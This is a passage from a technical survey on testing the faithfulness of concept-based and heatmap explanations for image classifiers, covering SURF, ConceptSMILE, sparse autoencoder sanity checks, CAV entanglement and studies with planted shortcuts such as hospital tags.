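Kumar and Ahuja extend the objection to concepts in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT by deleting concepts from the activations. This produces unnatural activations, and it may also leave part of a concept behind or disturb other concepts. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion is too unreliable to measure faithfulness.

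Researchers usually respond by making the replacements more realistic, for example by blurring or inpainting. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur only for insertion and kept a constant colour for deletion, because blurring a small region removes too little information. One concept method instead changes how the network processes the image, so that the network ignores the hidden region. Averaging the output over plausible replacements is more accurate but takes a lot of computation.

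The objection is weaker when a developer compares two maps of the same image, because both tests involve unnatural inputs. It still applies because the tests remove pixels in different shapes, and one shape may distort the network's output more than the other.

### SURF: predicting the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the image and the activations unchanged. It checks whether the concepts and importances in an explanation are enough to calculate the model's output. The calculation is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model:

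ŷᵢ = Σ_k αᵢₖ × cᵢₖ,

where cᵢₖ is the strength of concept k in the image, αᵢₖ its importance for class i, and ŷᵢ the predicted class score. If an explanation of "zebra" lists stripes with strength 3 and importance 2, and grass with strength 1 and importance 0.5, the surrogate predicts 6.5. If the network's actual score is 9, the explanation is off by 2.5.

The surrogate is deliberately simple because it represents the reasoning a reader has to do. A reader cannot learn how the model reached its answer from an explanation that needs a million more multiplications to predict the output.

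SURF has two error measures, both averaged over the test images:

- The score error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all classes, where yᵢ is the network's score.
- The probability error is ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, after converting both sets of scores into probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1.

For example, if the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. Each measure makes up for a weakness of the other. Class scores have no fixed scale, and averaging over many classes dilutes an error on the predicted class. Probabilities are easier to interpret but hide errors among the unlikely classes.

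There is no true faithfulness score to check a measure against, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose order they knew. At the last layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights themselves are therefore a perfect explanation. For the second explanation they kept these directions but drew the importances at random, and for the third they drew both at random. They compared SURF with the measures that earlier researchers had introduced alongside ICE and ConceptSHAP, using a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about 100 kinds of object. Each cell gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the network chose the same class (top-1 agreement), followed by the probability error:

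| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

An explanation with random importances gets a perfect score on ICE's measure, because the measure uses only the rebuilt activations. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use the importances either, and its surrogate, a small trained network with about a million parameters, did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, although its probability error is nearly the same for random importances as for a fully random explanation. Its score error separates those two better (2.70 against 3.17).

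### What SURF found

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Top-1 agreement | Probability error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
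| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions instead of one, and CDISCO finds concepts with a factorisation related to PCA.

CRAFT's surrogate usually chose the right class, yet its probability error was close to that of a fully random explanation. For example, suppose the network gives "lemon" a probability of 0.9, while the surrogate gives it 0.02 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other classes. "Lemon" still comes first, but the probability error is about 0.88. The rank correlation between CRAFT's predicted class scores and the real ones was also just 0.068, so a wrong scale is not its only problem. Even the SAE's rank correlation was only 0.366.

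The test is harder for some methods than for others. CRAFT and ICE find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, but SURF also uses those concepts to predict the class's score for every other image. For example, concepts that predict the "lemon" score well on images of lemons can fail on images of bicycles. The SAE is better suited to the test because it learns its concepts from all classes together. CRAFT's result is therefore strong evidence against using its concepts to reconstruct the whole output, but weaker evidence against using them to study one class.

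On a network that predicts facial attributes, however, MCD did better than the SAE. It had a lower score error (2.83 against 3.16) and reproduced 96.6% of the attributes correctly, against 81.9%. For a network that estimates age from a face, the SAE's surrogate was off by an average of 3.67 years. With more concepts, MCD and HU-MCD improved and then levelled off, while CRAFT and ICE improved little or became worse.

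SURF applies only to the final layer. The network is non-linear between an earlier layer and the output, so a linear surrogate could fail there even if the concepts were right. A developer therefore cannot use SURF to check whether a network detects a hospital tag in its middle layers.

### Auditing concepts one by one

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested each concept separately, because a single score for a method can hide differences between its concepts. The study used 40 retinal photographs from four public datasets and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, outlined the concepts in the image, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes pictures and text, reported them in answer to a fixed question.

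For each photograph, Mollapour and colleagues blacked out random combinations of about seven superpixels and recorded how much each concept's score changed. They then fitted decision trees that predict the change from the mask, much as LIME fits a line. The audit has five measures:

- Attribution accuracy: whether the important regions match the medically relevant ones.
- Fidelity: how well the trees predict the changes in the concept's score.
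- Faithfulness: the correlation between how much of the concept's region is hidden and how much its score changes.
- Stability: how far the important regions stay the same after adding a date or a hospital logo to the image.
- Consistency: how little the result varies between repeated runs.

The results differed between concepts, so a single average can be misleading. For Qwen2.5-VL, the faithfulness correlation on the four datasets was between 0.58 and 0.71 for blood vessels, but between 0.18 and 0.45 for lesions. Stability scores can also be misleading on their own, because a stable explanation may have little connection with the evidence. On one dataset, adding a date left the important regions for lesions unchanged, a perfect stability score of 1.00, but the faithfulness correlation was only 0.18.

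MedSAM's concepts were easier to predict from the masks than Qwen2.5-VL's (an average R² of 0.85 against 0.51), but they were not always more faithful. For blood vessels, MedSAM's correlations were lower than Qwen2.5-VL's on all four datasets.

With ten images per dataset, these figures are rough. Black patches are also unrealistic in a retinal photograph, and one of seven patches is much larger than most lesions. More importantly for validation, ConceptSMILE tests whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image, not whether a diagnosis depends on the concept. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not causal proof. They also had to leave out Gemini, Google's commercial model, because their many altered images appeared to trigger the provider's usage restrictions. An outside auditor could face the same restrictions.

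### Copying concepts between images

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, tested whether concepts affect the final prediction by copying them from one image to another. Their network classifies pictures of faces as real or fake. At one of its later layers, they learned 16 concepts and wrote the activations of each picture as a neutral base plus a combination of concept directions. They then built artificial activations:

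new activations = base of picture A + concepts of picture B.

If the concepts determine the prediction, the network should now classify A's activations as it classifies B. It did so 87.34% of the time. In another test, adding or removing concepts in misclassified pictures corrected 99.8% of the errors.

Both figures need a baseline, which Vanian and colleagues do not report. About 78% of the test pictures are fake. If the pairs were random and the network classified most pictures correctly, A and B would already have the same label about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). A copy that changed nothing would appear to succeed that often. The effect is the improvement over that level, which is still considerable.

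The correction rate is harder to interpret, because a large enough change in many directions could push the activations across the boundary between real and fake. Comparing it with the rate for changes of the same size in random directions would show how much the concepts contribute. Neither test establishes that the concepts' names are right, and the concept "real-skin" is present in every picture, including all the fakes. The experiments give good evidence that these directions influence the detector, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about skin, eyes and mouths as a person would.

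### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

SAEs, which did well under SURF, also need to be compared with a baseline. Most of the relevant tests use language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features consistently beat its baselines on automated interpretability, especially in the early layers. An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a feature, based on texts that activate it, predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

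A high score may not reflect anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not separate trained language models from models with random weights. This comparison is the counterpart of the weight-randomisation test for heatmaps. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word and is easy to describe.

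Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They froze its dictionary of directions at random values, allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from a random start, or froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. On the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

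| Test | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known properties, such as sentiment, from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last two rows are downstream tasks, which test whether the features are useful for something. Korznikov and colleagues cite other 2025 studies in which SAEs underperformed in practical applications.

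One reply is that "random" is too strong a word for some of these baselines. The limited-movement version keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Each direction can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such an SAE can learn a great deal. Its good scores show that the tests do not require precise directions, but not that the trained features are meaningless.

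Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations, so that they could check the results against known features. They generated the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every feature was equally common. The failure therefore depends on the SAE's design. The bias towards common features is the main concern for a developer looking for shortcuts, because a tag that appears on few images could be missing from the dictionary.

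TopK has a different weakness on real models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them, and TopK designs varied more than an older type. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a practical way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

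On that view, an SAE feature that responds to hospital tags is a good reason to test the model on images with and without tags. Failing to find such a feature is weak evidence that the model ignores the tags, since another SAE trained on the same activations might contain one.

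## Concept vectors tested on data with known concepts

A CAV can be stable from run to run and still represent something other than its label. This is hard to detect on ordinary photographs because nobody knows which concepts the network uses. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset, Elements, in which they choose the concepts and can work out which ones an accurate network needs. They used it to study three weaknesses of CAVs: entanglement with other concepts, disagreement between layers, and dependence on position. They then looked for the same weaknesses in CAVs for a skin-cancer classifier.

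### The Elements dataset

An Elements image contains four figures at random positions. Each figure has a shape, a colour and a texture, and also varies in size and brightness. The simple version has four shapes, three colours and three textures. Every pair or triple of these properties is a class, such as "red triangles" or "striped red triangles", which gives 69 classes. An image belongs to every class that it contains an example of.

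Even though the rule behind the labels is known, a network could have learned to predict them using a shortcut. The choice of classes removes the most obvious shortcuts. A striped square next to a plain triangle does not count as a striped triangle, so the network has to detect which properties belong to the same figure. It also has to represent every shape, colour and texture separately, because each combination is a separate class. On a larger version of the dataset, a small convolutional network reached 99.98% accuracy on validation images. In a network this accurate, the concepts in a class's name should raise the class score, while any other concept should lower it or have no effect.

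This answer is inferred from accuracy, so it reliably identifies which concepts the network needs but is less reliable for small influences on the score.

### Entanglement

A CAV is entangled if it responds to another concept besides its own. To produce this effect, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements that differ only in the association between red and triangles. In the first, every combination is equally common. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be blue or green. In the third, all triangles are red and all red figures are triangles.

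They then measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle", which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The CAVs for the two concepts had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, CAVs for "red" were nearly as similar to those for "triangle" as to other CAVs for "red".

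Even the small association distorted the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in the first version, but "red" also scored high in the second. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network misclassified none of them. It evidently does not need red to recognise a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score to the association between the CAVs.

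For example, suppose a layer has two activations, the first measuring redness and the second measuring how triangular a figure is. In the second version, all red figures are triangles, so the probe images for "red" contain only red triangles. The classifier that separates them from random images may then learn the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the class score depends only on the second activation, its gradient is (0, 1), and the dot product of this gradient with the CAV is 0.6 for every image. "Red" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, although redness has no effect on the class.

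The error count does not rule out a small effect of redness. In the second version, every red figure is a triangle, so the network could treat redness as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes.

Entanglement can also be negative. The CAVs for colours pointed partly away from each other because each figure has only one colour. A step towards "red" is therefore also a step away from "green" and "blue", so the TCAV score for "red" includes the effect of moving away from those colours.

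Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and comparing them with the expected similarities. This requires a CAV for each concept, so it cannot detect entanglement with a concept nobody has thought of. A high similarity also does not show which of the two concepts the network uses.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes separating the directions after they are found. In celebrity photographs, the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both are common in pictures of men. The method adds a penalty that pushes such directions towards right angles while keeping each one aligned with its own concept. It needs some pictures in which the concepts occur apart, because if every beard came with a necktie, the data could not determine which direction was which.

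### Disagreement between layers

The proof that a CAV in one layer cannot have exactly the same effect as one in a later layer, except for an unusual kind of network, leaves open how often the TCAV scores conflict. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with a consistency score. For one concept and one class, let p be the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. The consistency is

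|2p − 1|,

which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, six of them on the same side, it is 0.5.

| | Elements | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share of pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Most pairs are therefore consistent, but a developer who tests a single layer has a fair chance of picking a concept whose results differ between layers. For "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. The positive result must be misleading, since a cross is not evidence of a square. A developer could not have detected this from the accuracy of the CAVs, because the linear classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested.

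With photographs, there is no known correct answer to check the results against. In a ResNet-50, "striped" raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Both results may be correct, because the CAVs from different layers may represent different aspects of the concept. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images that matched the CAV for "car", the images for early layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

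The last layer of many classifiers is a poor choice for TCAV because the gradient there is the same for every image, so each CAV gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

Testing several layers reveals conflicts between their results, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the CAVs in all layers come from the same probe images. If those images contain only red triangles, the CAVs in every layer can fail to separate colour from shape and give the same wrong result.

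### Dependence on position

In a convolutional layer, the activations form a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each one. A CAV for this layer therefore has entries for every position, and it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues compute spatial norms, which measure the length of the CAV at each position:

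norm at a position = √(sum of the squared CAV entries at that position).

For example, a CAV on a grid with two positions and two channels might have entries (0.48, −0.64) on the left and (0.36, 0.48) on the right. The spatial norms are 0.8 and 0.6, so both sides can contribute to the TCAV score, the left somewhat more. Averaging the entries instead would give −0.08 on the left and wrongly make that side look as if it hardly counts. Where the norm is 0, the gradient at that position has no effect on the score.

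When the probe images contained red figures only on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero on the right. When the figures were everywhere, the norms averaged over many CAVs were uniform, but each single CAV had its own uneven pattern, which depended on the random negatives.

This dependence can be used to test whether a network treats left and right alike. Nicolson and colleagues trained one CAV on images with stripes on the left and another on images with stripes on the right, then compared their TCAV scores. They used a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes left" scored high, while the scores for "stripes right" often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. A developer could use the same comparison to test whether a ruler affects a diagnosis only when it lies along one edge of the picture.

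Two similar scores would not prove that the network treats both sides alike, since TCAV counts only the signs of the effects, not their sizes. Uniform norms would not prove it either, because they describe the CAV and not the class score. Spatial norms also do not work for transformers, which process images without this fixed grid of channels. In a preliminary test, the scores of a vision transformer still varied with position, though much less than those of a ResNet-50.

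### The melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with an AUC of 0.91. They modelled the experiment on an earlier study that had used CAVs for skin-cancer diagnosis. Experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for three possible confounders (rulers, dark corners and dark borders), which may be associated with the diagnosis but are not signs of disease. For each concept they trained 30 CAVs on 70 images.

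| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the CAV's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random images | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Images with the feature labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random images | 80–90% |

From the TCAV scores alone, a developer could have concluded that the network relied on clinical features, as a dermatologist would, and not on confounders such as rulers. Irregular clinical features raised the melanoma score, as a dermatologist would expect, and many clinical concepts influenced the score in the same direction in every layer. The scores for the confounders were often not significant.

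The accuracies undermine the first half of that conclusion. A classifier with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so its CAV is hardly better than an arbitrary direction. Replacing the random negatives with "absent" images raised the accuracy, but the CAVs of concepts with opposite meanings then tended to be the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and of zero or less with every other concept. The two concepts share "absent" images as negatives, so both CAVs may represent little more than the difference from those images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores, even though the two sets gave similar scores.

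The CAVs for the confounders were usable, but the tests gave no clear result. The norms for "dark borders" were high only at the top of the image, which suggested a bias in the probe images. Flipping those images at random improved the classifiers and gave significant results in more layers. Even then, "ruler" raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in another, although the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than a percentage point. The second layer was the network's last block, which Nicolson and colleagues had left out of their ImageNet tests because each CAV can only score 0 or 1 there. They found weak evidence that "dark corners" had an influence.

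A TCAV score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of the CAV. If the accuracy is low, the score may not concern the named concept at all. Even high accuracy shows only that the layer distinguishes images with a ruler from images without one, and the diagnosis may not depend on that distinction. The comparison also shows that CAVs favour visually simple concepts, such as a ruler, because these are easy to separate from other images. TCAV works worst for the subtle clinical features that would justify the diagnosis, which are the concepts a doctor would most want to confirm.

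### Different probe datasets, different explanations

The "absent" images affected the CAVs only as negative examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced the whole probe dataset. They used concepts from two labelled image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

A simple method that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels gave very different explanations with ADE20k and Pascal. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that labels individual neurons also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels with the two datasets, including one that was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

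The CAVs also differed. For 32 concepts that occurred often enough in both collections, the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. Both sets nevertheless recognised their concepts well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Many directions can separate the same concept from its background, and the one a classifier finds depends on what else is in the pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

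Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This avoids explaining hockey arenas in terms of toys and roads, but the probe dataset will also share any correlations in the training data. Elements drew its probe and training images from the same distribution, which is why "red" and "triangle" became entangled. If most training images with a hospital tag also show pneumonia, a matching probe dataset will produce a CAV for "hospital tag" that partly represents pneumonia. A developer can compare results from a matching dataset with those from one that breaks the suspected correlation, although the second may contain images unlike any the network has seen.

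### Shortcuts the network never learned

Correlations in the probe data can make a model appear to use a feature that was absent from its training data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope-lens artefact. They then inserted the lens into the probe images, more often in those with melanoma, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

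The audit covered nine artefacts and nine diagnoses, whose importance scores added up to 100%. One method was a linear probe, a classifier like the one behind a CAV, scored by how well it predicts the concept from the activations. Its score for the lens rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, about twice what the lens would get if all 18 scores were equal. Two CAV-based scores also stayed high. The network may react to an unfamiliar object, but it cannot have learned the lens as a shortcut.

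Rane and colleagues propose an alternative, ICON, which considers all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. The lens's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. When they trained other networks with the lens in up to 90% of the melanoma images, the score rose to 43%, so the low score was not simply due to ICON being unable to detect the lens.

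ICON was also tested on ToyBrains, a generator of artificial images that, like Elements, provides a known answer. Researchers could change each concept at its source and measure how much the activations varied as a result. In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. As irrelevant concepts became more strongly correlated with relevant ones, the importance that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON gave them rose by at most a fifth.

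In a network that estimates age from brain scans, for example, the linear probe ranked employment status as the most important concept apart from age itself, presumably because older people are more often retired. ICON gave employment status no importance. A statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate once age was known.

ICON's rule for shared variation reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut that almost always accompanies the diagnosis, because it might attribute the variation they share to the diagnosis. The method assumes that the network represents concepts along straight directions, and it can assess only the concepts on its list. It reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained, about 22% for the age estimates. Rane and colleagues advise following up any concept ICON flags with a targeted test.

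### Concepts harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub and then infers the room. This is doubtful if bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how hard concepts and classes are to recognise, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. Average precision is high when a model ranks the images that show a concept or class above those that do not.

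The median score was 7.6% for a widely used set of everyday concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are meant to explain. For the CUB birds, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

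Part of this gap may come from how the scores were measured. The scene scores come from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on top of a network trained for another task. The concept scores might rise with more labelled examples of bathtubs or a more flexible classifier, though using a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. The result is still relevant to TCAV, because a CAV is also a linear classifier.

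Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The rulers in the melanoma images would easily meet such a requirement, but it is still unclear whether the network uses them.

### How many concepts people can handle

A correct explanation is of little use if it is too long to follow. One widely used set has 1,197 concepts, and the bird bottleneck models have 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to mark which of the listed concepts were present in images. When the list had 8 concepts, participants recognised 71.7% of those in the image and took a median of 17.4 seconds. With 16 they recognised 61.0% in 27.5 seconds, and with 32 they recognised 56.8% in 46.2 seconds.

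The participants also chose among explanations of five different lengths, knowing that longer ones matched the network's predictions more often. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts.

The figure of 32 concepts is a rough guide, since it rests mainly on participants' preferences and on the list lengths the study offered. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Recognition was already getting worse as lists grew from 8 to 16 concepts, so there is no sharp threshold at 32.

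A short list of concepts may omit the one that matters. Rane and colleagues recommend auditing with every available labelled concept, which is compatible with the recommendation to keep the list short if the developer tests many concepts but reports only the few with a substantial effect. The developer should also report the share of the network's behaviour that those few leave unexplained.

### Manipulating a CAV

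A CAV depends heavily on its probe images, so anyone who controls them can influence the explanation without changing the network. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) showed that altered concept images can change TCAV results significantly. Adding random noise to the images also changed the results, so the method is fragile even without a deliberate attack.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice of negative examples is rather arbitrary, and show that an attacker can also use these examples to manipulate a CAV and push the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. Their attack is a worst case that works directly on the activations, and finding real pictures with the same effect may be harder. For networks designed to predict concepts, Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that alter an input so that a predicted concept appears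 or disappears while the final prediction stays the same.

A company could also get a favourable result without any attack, by exploiting the variation between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a TCAV score that is 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A company that wanted to show that a network ignores a hospital tag could repeat the analysis and report only the run that scored 0.5.

An auditor can guard against this by choosing the probe images independently, fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring the developer to publish the images with the scores. Repeating the test with several sets of negatives shows whether the result depends on a particular set. These steps don't help if every available set has the same flaw, for example if all the radiographs with a hospital tag come from the ward with the sickest patients.

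## Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

TCAV can test only for shortcuts that a developer already suspects. Heatmaps and concept-discovery methods might draw attention to ones nobody suspected. To test this, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the network learned it, and check whether the explanations would have alerted a person who did not know about it.

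### A planted tag, stripe and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a finished network without knowing that it detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag. They recreated this situation with hand radiographs sorted into five stages of bone development, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they chose one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands, and added an artefact to its training images. The artefact was a tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They counted the blur as non-visible because a viewer can easily overlook it.

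A network trained on such images could still ignore the artefact, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the artefact that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the artefact, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class:

spurious score = P(prediction with artefact = chosen class, given prediction without it ≠ chosen class).

If the network classifies 200 hands as something other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes the classification of 180 of them to pre-puberty, the spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for an artefact, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. The score is a behavioural test that needs no explanation method, but only somebody who knows the artefact can compute it.

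They then compared heatmaps from faulty and clean networks, using the similarity index SSIM:

- The known-shortcut measure compares the faulty network's map of an image that contains the artefact with an ideal map that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- The unknown-shortcut measure compares the faulty and clean networks' maps of images without the artefact. A high value is bad, because a developer who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
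- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of images with the artefact. A high value is bad, because the clean network would also appear to use it.

By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. These are the averages for the hand radiographs:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
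|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlight the tag when the image contains one, and none reveals the blur. They also highlight the tag fairly often for networks that don't use it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network uses it. Guided Backpropagation does best on the known tag and worst on the other two tag measures, as expected of a method whose maps mostly depict the image and barely change when the network's weights do.

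The unknown-shortcut values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal a tag the developer doesn't know about. However, a value of 0.37 means the two networks' maps look rather different, though two clean networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much. A stronger argument for the conclusion is that, in practice, the map has nothing to highlight in an image without a tag, and the engineer has no clean network to compare with.

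TCAV did better when the developer already suspected the shortcut. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripe when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms on clean networks than the heatmaps did. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. They also compared TCAV scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, and found no significant difference between faulty and clean networks, so those scores would not have led a developer to think of a tag.

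Concept discovery does not require the user to name a concept first, so Adebayo and colleagues also examined ACE, which clusters image segments. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. ACE might still have found the tag, since a dozen tag segments from 50 images could form a cluster, but Adebayo and colleagues tested only the segmentation.

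### The blinded study

Measures of similarity cannot establish what a person would notice. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a model before. They told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The medians were:

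| Explanation | Not told, clean model | Not told, faulty model | Told, clean model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 means undecided and would not stop a deployment. The influential training images lowered the clean model's rating as much as the faulty model's, so they did not help people tell the two apart. A warning without an explanation did not help either.

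A quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and a radiologist looking at radiographs might notice more than the participants did when looking at dogs. Asking people to rate a model for deployment is also only one way to test explanations. Other tests ask people to predict the model's outputs.

### Artefacts without a clear outline

All four heatmap methods in the 2022 experiments use gradients, as does TCAV, so the results may not hold for gradient-free methods. Occlusion should raise fewer false alarms, since covering a tag that the network ignores should hardly change the output. But it cannot do better on images without a tag, because there is nothing to cover.

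Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, had already tested one gradient-free method, LIME, along with four others. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds themselves no longer predicted anything. They then added an artefact to the images in one of the new classes: a blurred edge, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. A network that classifies more than 95% of new images correctly must be using the artefact. A correct heatmap should therefore put nearly all its attribution in the region that the artefact can affect, region R:

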